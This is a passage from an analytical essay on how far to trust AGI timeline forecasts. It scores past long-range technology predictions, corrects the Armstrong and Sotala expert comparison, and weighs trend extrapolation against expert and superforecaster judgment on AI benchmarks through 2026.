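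Many experts are also fairly new to their field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, and most said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. Their intuitions therefore come largely from the same few years as the trends, so agreement between the two is not strong evidence for either.

A forecaster who can question experts directly should ask which obstacle makes them expect AGI to arrive late, and then ask for separate probabilities with and without that obstacle. Suppose an expert gives AGI only a 20% chance by the end of 2036 because continual learning is unsolved. The expert might put the chance at 60% if someone solves it by 2031 and 5% if not. Together, these numbers imply a chance *p* of a solution by 2031 such that 0.60*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.20, which makes *p* about 27%. The forecaster can compare that figure with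 other evidence about continual learning, and she also knows how far this expert's forecast should move if a solution appears.

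## Checking how earlier long-range predictions turned out

Expert surveys and trend extrapolations give very different chances of AGI by the end of 2036, and nobody can check either for another ten years. But people have made long-range technology forecasts for decades, and many of the deadlines have passed. Scoring those forecasts fairly can show how far to trust a confident date.

### How to score an old prediction

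Before scoring a prediction, the scorer has to decide what it meant. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which looked for lessons in past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. That is easy to check. It also includes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on how strictly the scorer reads it. She should choose an interpretation before looking up what happened, or she will be tempted to choose the one that suits her opinion of the forecaster.

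A reviewer should keep a separate count of the forecasts she can't settle. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but Mullins's team had the time and evidence to settle only 435. The team counted 152 of those as successes, a hit rate of 35%. The rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20%, if every unsettled forecast was wrong, to 63%, if every one was right.

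The sample should include forgotten forecasts as well as famous failures such as Rutherford's and Wilbur Wright's. Mullins tried to extract every forecast in each document, but Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents.

Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% accuracy for his own predictions, with only 3% wrong. Independent judges have seldom given futurists scores this high.

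Finally, a hit rate means little without a baseline, because anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Mullins used random guessing as the baseline. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast *t* years long, the window covers 1 + 0.6*t* years. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the longest forecast in the sample plus the largest error, so a random guess has a (1 + 0.6*t*)/59 chance of success. The average chance for forecasts of one to 36 years is 21%.

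This baseline matters for Mullins's conclusion that no length of forecast was more accurate than another, because long forecasts have wider windows, so they are easier to get right by luck. The table applies Mullins's formula to each group, assuming every length within a group is equally common.

| Length of forecast | Forecasts | Hit rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
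| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 31% |

Ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those for more than 20 years hardly beat it.

The baseline is doubtful because it assumes that every predicted event eventually happens. Mullins found a date for the event in only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. If guesses could succeed only on those 236, the overall baseline would fall from 21% to about 12%. A poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation of the existing trend would be a better comparison, but neither exists for most old forecasts.

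### What the collections show

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published one of the first large Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Mullins's team checked 61 of the panel's forecasts and found 9 to 11 successes, depending on which of the report's tables one uses. That is about one in six, no better than Mullins's random-guess baseline.

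These forecasts are hard to judge partly because their wording is ambiguous. The panel expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or the ordinary vaccines that doctors already used. It also expected soldiers to carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast, but they still counted it as a failure.

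Three years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

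Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the first list a higher chance than that. They were therefore far too confident, even by the standards of futurists.

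About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. According to Albright, forecasters could see far ahead in computing and communication because those technologies were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady pace in 1967.

The individual items suggest another explanation. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. Computers, satellites and lasers all existed in 1967, so fulfilling these forecasts meant improving and spreading known inventions. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were human hibernation for days and for years, which nobody knew how to achieve. The pattern isn't perfect, since the other two were cheap missile defence and the peaceful use of nuclear explosives,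 which already existed. Still, if missing inventions explain the difference, the 80% for computing is a poor guide to AGI, even though AGI would run on computers.

Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys since 1971 and has checked how the early ones turned out. Some twenty years after the first survey, roughly two-thirds of its topics had come true at least partly, but well under half had come true fully. Comparing this record with RAND's therefore requires knowing how each scorer treated partial successes.

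Mullins also compared forecasting methods.

| Method | Documents | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 4 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 1 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

These figures are only thin evidence that trends predict better than experts. Almost all the expert forecasts in the last row come from one panel, in the 1964 RAND study. The three documents that used quantitative trends scored 68%, 43% and 20%, a wider spread than the one between methods. They also covered different subjects (space technology, city populations and farming), so the subject or the particular authors could explain as much as the method does.

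In an earlier and larger study, Mullins's team checked 1,055 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave more accurate dates, as in the later study. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, whereas two-thirds of the expert forecasts in the later study had no recorded date.

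### Why Muehlhauser thinks the record teaches little

Muehlhauser's main finding in 2019 was that he had learned very little of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because of vague wording and missing baselines. He also found that the information needed to check a precise forecast is often missing, sometimes because governments have stopped measuring the quantity being forecast.

The biggest problem with using past predictions to judge an AI timeline is probably that most of them lack probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90%. Most of the forecasters whose records survive said "likely" or "possible" or didn't state their confidence at all, so scorers can count their hits but can't measure their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are an exception only because Muehlhauser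 worked hard to extract a number from their text.

His remaining reasons concern the forecasters and their methods. Most forecasters didn't expect anyone to check their work, so they had little incentive to be accurate. No one assigned methods to forecasters at random, so a difference in accuracy doesn't show that the method caused it. And past forecasters may have little in common with present ones, who can learn from research on calibration and base rates that Kahn and Wiener never had.

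He regarded Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts as the closest thing to a good test, because the questions were precise and the forecasters gave probabilities. But when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates.

Muehlhauser's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was also unhappy with the study it had paid for. The original version of his article, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, includes a note advising against drawing major conclusions from the study. One problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This means a 1969 forecast of a city's population in 2000 counts as correct if the city first reached that size any time from 1991 to 2009. If the city was growing fast, the forecast could be far off and still count as correct.

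These are good reasons to distrust comparisons between methods and to ignore differences of a few percentage points, but weaker reasons to dismiss a gap as large as Kahn and Wiener's. Different judges might have counted 35 or 55 of the pair's 100 predictions as correct, but they are very unlikely to have counted 90.

### Two readings of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Dan Luu both examined the records of well-known futurists and reached nearly opposite verdicts.

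On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky discussed predictions by science-fiction writers including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He thought Asimov and Clarke had similar hit rates but Asimov's successes were more impressive. He concluded that these writers "weren't infallible oracles, but they weren't blindly casting about either." He acknowledged that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, and that other readers might judge the same predictions differently.

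Luu was much harsher. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and the designer Buckminster Fuller made too few checkable predictions to rate, though his accuracy on those seemed very low. Luu blamed Kaku's failures on "panacea thinking", or expecting one development, such as quantum physics or biotechnology, to solve nearly everything. John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers, probably did better on the big picture than nearly all the others in Luu's group, but his predictions were too vague to score.

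The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Karnofsky and Luu mostly judged different people and neither had a baseline. Karnofsky asked whether long-range prediction is possible at all, and a few impressive hits are enough to suggest that it is. Luu's results bear more on whether to believe a particular futurist, which depends as much on the misses as on the hits. Someone who wants to use a futurist's date for AGI needs to answer this second question.

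### Missing inventions or expecting them too early

When forecasters predicted an event and were wrong, it was usually because the event didn't happen in time. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had not arrived by 2000. Of the 271 failed forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 84 predicted events that happened outside the allowed window. The other 187 have no recorded date, either because the event still hadn't happened by 2018 or because the forecast was that an existing situation would continue, and the team did not look for dates for forecasts of that kind.

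Mullins nevertheless concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That holds only for forecasts of events that happened. Suppose ten forecasters each predict a different invention for 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four never arrive. The average error for the six that arrived is zero, but seven of the ten forecasts were too early.

An average timing error can mislead because it leaves out predicted events that haven't happened. Only 19 of the RAND panel's 58 expert forecasts in the analysis had a recorded date for the event, and those 19 events happened on average six years earlier than predicted. That average makes the panel look too pessimistic, although most of what it predicted had not happened.

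None of these scores can measure the inventions that forecasters left out. That would require listing the most important inventions of, say, 1967 to 2000 without looking at any forecasts, then counting how many the forecasters had mentioned. Without such a count, we have only impressions. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that projecting the pace of progress in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have led people to expect far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. Electronics was the one large field where they would have expected too little. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* likewise calls most technology forecasts far too optimistic, but names mobile phones and computers as successes that surprised even some of their inventors.

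Kay's observation is also a reason to be cautious about extending trends. In 1967, this method worked for the field whose trends continued and failed for several whose trends did not. Albright could tell these fields apart in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1967 had to decide in advance which trends to extend.

A forecast of AGI is a prediction of when a specific event will happen, so the most common error in these collections, expecting too much too soon, is the one to worry about most. Because computing was an exception, this concern is weaker for AI than it would be for a new kind of aircraft.

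### AI predictions before 2015

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction was clear but wrong, since by 1985 computers could do very little of the work that people did.

Some of Simon's colleagues were less optimistic. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of a human adult. Most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast had failed by the early 1990s. The 50-year forecast expired around 2022, before any system clearly qualified, and the longest one can't be judged yet. Michie's survey is much less famous than Simon's prediction, and a history of AI that leaves it out makes the field look more uniformly overconfident than it was.

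Two other early predictions now attract attention because their dates are approaching. Kurzweil consistently predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. Passing the Turing test is a narrower achievement than AGI, because a machine could pass for human in conversation and still fail at many jobs. Legg's forecast will be hard to score whatever happens, because a 50% chance is consistent with either outcome.

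If both men turn out to be about right, that will be some evidence for their reasoning, but less than it seems. Many people published dates for AI, and if the dates are spread over a century, someone's will be close. To judge the predictions as a group, we need a collection that includes the forgotten ones.

### The Armstrong and Sotala study

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had found them by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

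Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. When a prediction concerned AI slightly below or above the human level, he used its date unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", which might mean a range or a deadline. These choices made the predictions comparable but removed any uncertainty the forecasters had expressed.

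The predicted dates varied so widely that experts often differed by fifty years. The predictions also clustered around twenty years out, with 34 of the 95 placing AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made. A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

A cluster of predictions around 20 years out doesn't by itself prove bias. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median arrival date is always about 20 years away, so a forecaster who believes this can give the same answer in 1970 and 1990 without contradicting herself. She would be mistaken, though, to state the median as a firm date.

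Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems to be wrong about most forecasters.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, most of them from before the late-1980s slump in AI funding and interest. The failures are not independent, because they all follow from AGI not having arrived by 2012. None of the predictions had succeeded, since those with later dates could not yet have come true.

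The study's most quoted claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of the 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%), and the rest of the two distributions also looked similar. If the claim were true, knowing about AI would seem not to help in forecasting it.

### The spreadsheet error

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison was a mistake. The public data did not record whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had a column for "expert authority", one of eight labels for how the forecaster had arrived at the date. That label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the 2012 paper.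 Sotala suggested that the label had been mistaken for expert status, and he and Armstrong agree that the finding rests on the error.

As a result, Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and two others each counted at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert", depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

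Armstrong then divided the forecasters into four groups by what they did.

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people who worked on AGI expecting it soonest and the miscellaneous last group expecting it latest. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

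The correction removes an argument against experts, but a difference between groups doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it.

The rest of the study doesn't depend on the faulty column. Forecasters disagreed by decades, so most of them must have been wrong by decades, whoever turns out to be closest. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead were still the most common in every group except the last. The argument from psychology, that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, is also unaffected. People who forecast AGI get no such feedback.

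Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work of a known kind, from progress by insight, which is much harder to time. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They took the age of the hypothesis as a hint that a proof was probably not close. They thought any insights needed for AI would be even harder to time, because nobody knew what those insights were, whereas mathematicians could at least state the hypothesis.

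Collections of published predictions probably also lean early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that voluntary public statements give median dates up to a decade earlier than surveys do, because people are more likely to publish a prediction of something soon. It estimates that asking groups selected for optimism, such as AGI researchers, makes the dates around two decades earlier. Both figures are guesses, but a forecaster who relies on a researcher's public statement should expect some bias toward early dates. A survey with a wider range of respondents removes part of this bias.

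## Choosing between trends and expert judgment

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2036, whereas the calculation that started from coding trends gave 30% to 60%. Older collections of predictions don't help much in choosing between these figures, because they seldom tested experts and extrapolation on the same questions. Newer studies have compared the two on energy costs, world politics and AI.

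### Why either method might do better

A trend already includes the effects of past inventions, and forecasters can test an extrapolation rule on old data. But extrapolation works only for a quantity that someone has been measuring, and only while the past rate of change remains a good guide.

Experts are often the only source of forecasts for a technology so new that nobody has collected data on it, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of research on energy costs. They can also use information that isn't yet widely available, but they have to turn it into a number by intuition.

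### Energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which specialists give a central estimate and a range for a future cost. The other forecasts came from four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law, started from various years in the past.

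The models predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts were probably overconfident, since their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models' ranges.

Both methods underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts of 2019 costs were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, a change that the experts had not anticipated and the historical data did not reflect.

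This is good evidence for extrapolating costs over a few years, but it covers one sector in one period, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. The team warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. They also had to leave out technologies without a cost record, where experts are most needed.

Researchers have tried to improve expert forecasts by having the experts consider more factors. In one approach, technical specialists work in several rounds with people who understand policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. Wider ranges should help, because actual costs have often fallen outside the experts' ranges. But they don't correct a median that is too high.

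Another approach is to ask experts only about what they can judge reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customising it needs. Past data on technologies with similar ratings then supply the rate at which costs fall. The projected ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A forecaster could try something similar for AI by asking researchers whether each missing ability has a quick and reliable test, then estimating dates from how long AI took to acquire earlier abilities with and without such a test.

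### Political experts against simple rules

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran small forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. He reports in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more sophisticated statistical models outperformed the experts by a much wider margin. Knowing a subject well increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

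The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, and foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field. A researcher with a single theory of intelligence who predicts a date for AGI is making that kind of long-term forecast.

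Tetlock later argued that people had read too much into the study. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers et al., 2014) explains that it did little to encourage the experts to do their best. They took part anonymously, and the study named no winners or losers.

From 2011, Tetlock's team competed in a larger tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, with more than 200 questions and a public score. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets. Each year the team put the top 2% of its forecasters into groups of superforecasters, who kept their lead the following year.

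Forecasting is therefore partly a skill that people can learn. But the team measured these gains against other human forecasters, so the results don't show that superforecasters beat extrapolation. In addition, the questions were about events within the next few years, such as leadership changes and naval clashes, not about inventions.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about AI. Over four months, 169 people forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on near-term questions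 was related to beliefs about distant risks.

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three of these concern benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

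| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. The experts may have come closer because specialists expect more of their own field, rather than because they know it better. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, and were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while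 superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

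These results favour trends, but many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. A good average score over 38 mixed questions is therefore weak evidence of how well extrapolation works for AI.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

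In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that when they said six months, a listener should have expected six to 18 months.

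He included his own forecasts, some of them made as a LEAP panelist. The table compares a few of these with other people's forecasts and with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Measure | His forecast | Other forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | Mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
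| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | Lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of LEAP's groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

On FrontierMath, AI passed his forecast for 2026 a year early and nearly reached his forecast for 2030 more than three years early. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise when progress is steady. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so he should have treated it as equal to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says he had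 corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and 255 days of the year remained. By METR's estimates, the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon grows equally fast, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year at the slower rate and 5.8 hours at the faster one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, both slightly below the slower projection. Todd's forecast of six hours was slightly above the faster projection. METR published its estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, three days before the survey closed.

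LEAP's panel also expected the trend to slow later. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 2028 for the same milestone. Even at the slower rate, the trend would take the horizon from 1.5 to 8 hours by August 2027.

Forecasts varied widely around these medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. The institute hopes to learn what the most accurate panelists believe about other topics.

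An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered cash prizes, had also underestimated benchmark scores. But human forecasts of AI have sometimes been accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in 2023, looked back at the 32 milestones that AI Impacts had asked 352 researchers about in 2016 and concluded that the researchers had been "just right" overall.

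People who follow AI closely also forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through the AI Digest, a website about AI. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
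| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast months later, with more information, and expected only 32% a year after that. The forecasters' worst result was on Cybench, which Epoch AI thinks was partly because some respondents judged by how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from existing scores.

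### The mathematics forecasts

Experts' largest recorded error in forecasting AI was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054.

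In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe the flow of fluids. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* by Faisal credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Assuming a constant hazard rate, a median forecast of 2054, 30 years away, implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4%, of a solution within the 21 months that it took. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this result alone would not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. But they also underestimated AI in the tournament and in LEAP's surveys.

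Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

As late as January 2026, a writer who follows AI closely predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that the prediction seemed wrong by the summer, when AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, but that the outcome was less clear on closer inspection.

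Extrapolation alone would not have given the right date either. AI had solved no Millennium problems until September 2026, and people had been resolving famous conjectures at only about 0.6% a year. The steep trend was in test scores, and to use it, a forecaster had to judge that a system able to solve FrontierMath problems would soon solve open ones. Todd knew about the trend and judged otherwise. The experts' error weakens the claim that AI must take decades to produce new insights, but it doesn't show that a trend can predict when those insights will come.

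### Errors in trend-based forecasts

Trend-based forecasts of AI have also been wrong, mostly by underestimating the pace of progress. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

A few data points can support several trends. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and at the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow by the same factor each year. If she starts from 2%, the odds grew 34-fold during 2025, and another such year would bring the score to 96%. If she starts from 24%, they grew 2.2-fold, and another such year would bring it to 60%. At the end of 2025, she would have had to use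 her judgment to choose between these starting points. The best score was 94% by September 2026.

AI 2027, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research, made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. It was partly based on trends and assumed that progress would speed up as AI began to help with research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measured quantity with the scenario's. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

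The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario places the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, that rise would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

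AI 2027 is still one of the most accurate forecasts that Todd scored. It described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they thought reality might well lag behind the scenario.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, and faster even than AI 2027 projected. In that scenario, the largest AI company had annualised revenue (its current rate extended over a full year) of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

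The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey also underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion for three companies at the end of 2025 when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks this was only partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Todd's median forecast for 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high.

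### Why the record does not settle the date of AGI

Most of the AI results above have a common cause, so the long list of underestimates is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would multiply, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains all four. If the four are counted as one outcome, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 overlap in the same way.

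They also come from one period, in which progress sped up. Forecasters who extend the latest trend will do well while the faster progress lasts, and badly when it ends. In 1985, a forecaster who compared physicists' predictions of accelerator energy with the trend would have decided to trust the trend, just before it slowed down.

AGI requires more than high benchmark scores. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, AI had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, but it had not automated AI research. Epoch AI explains that RE-Bench tasks are unusually clean and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

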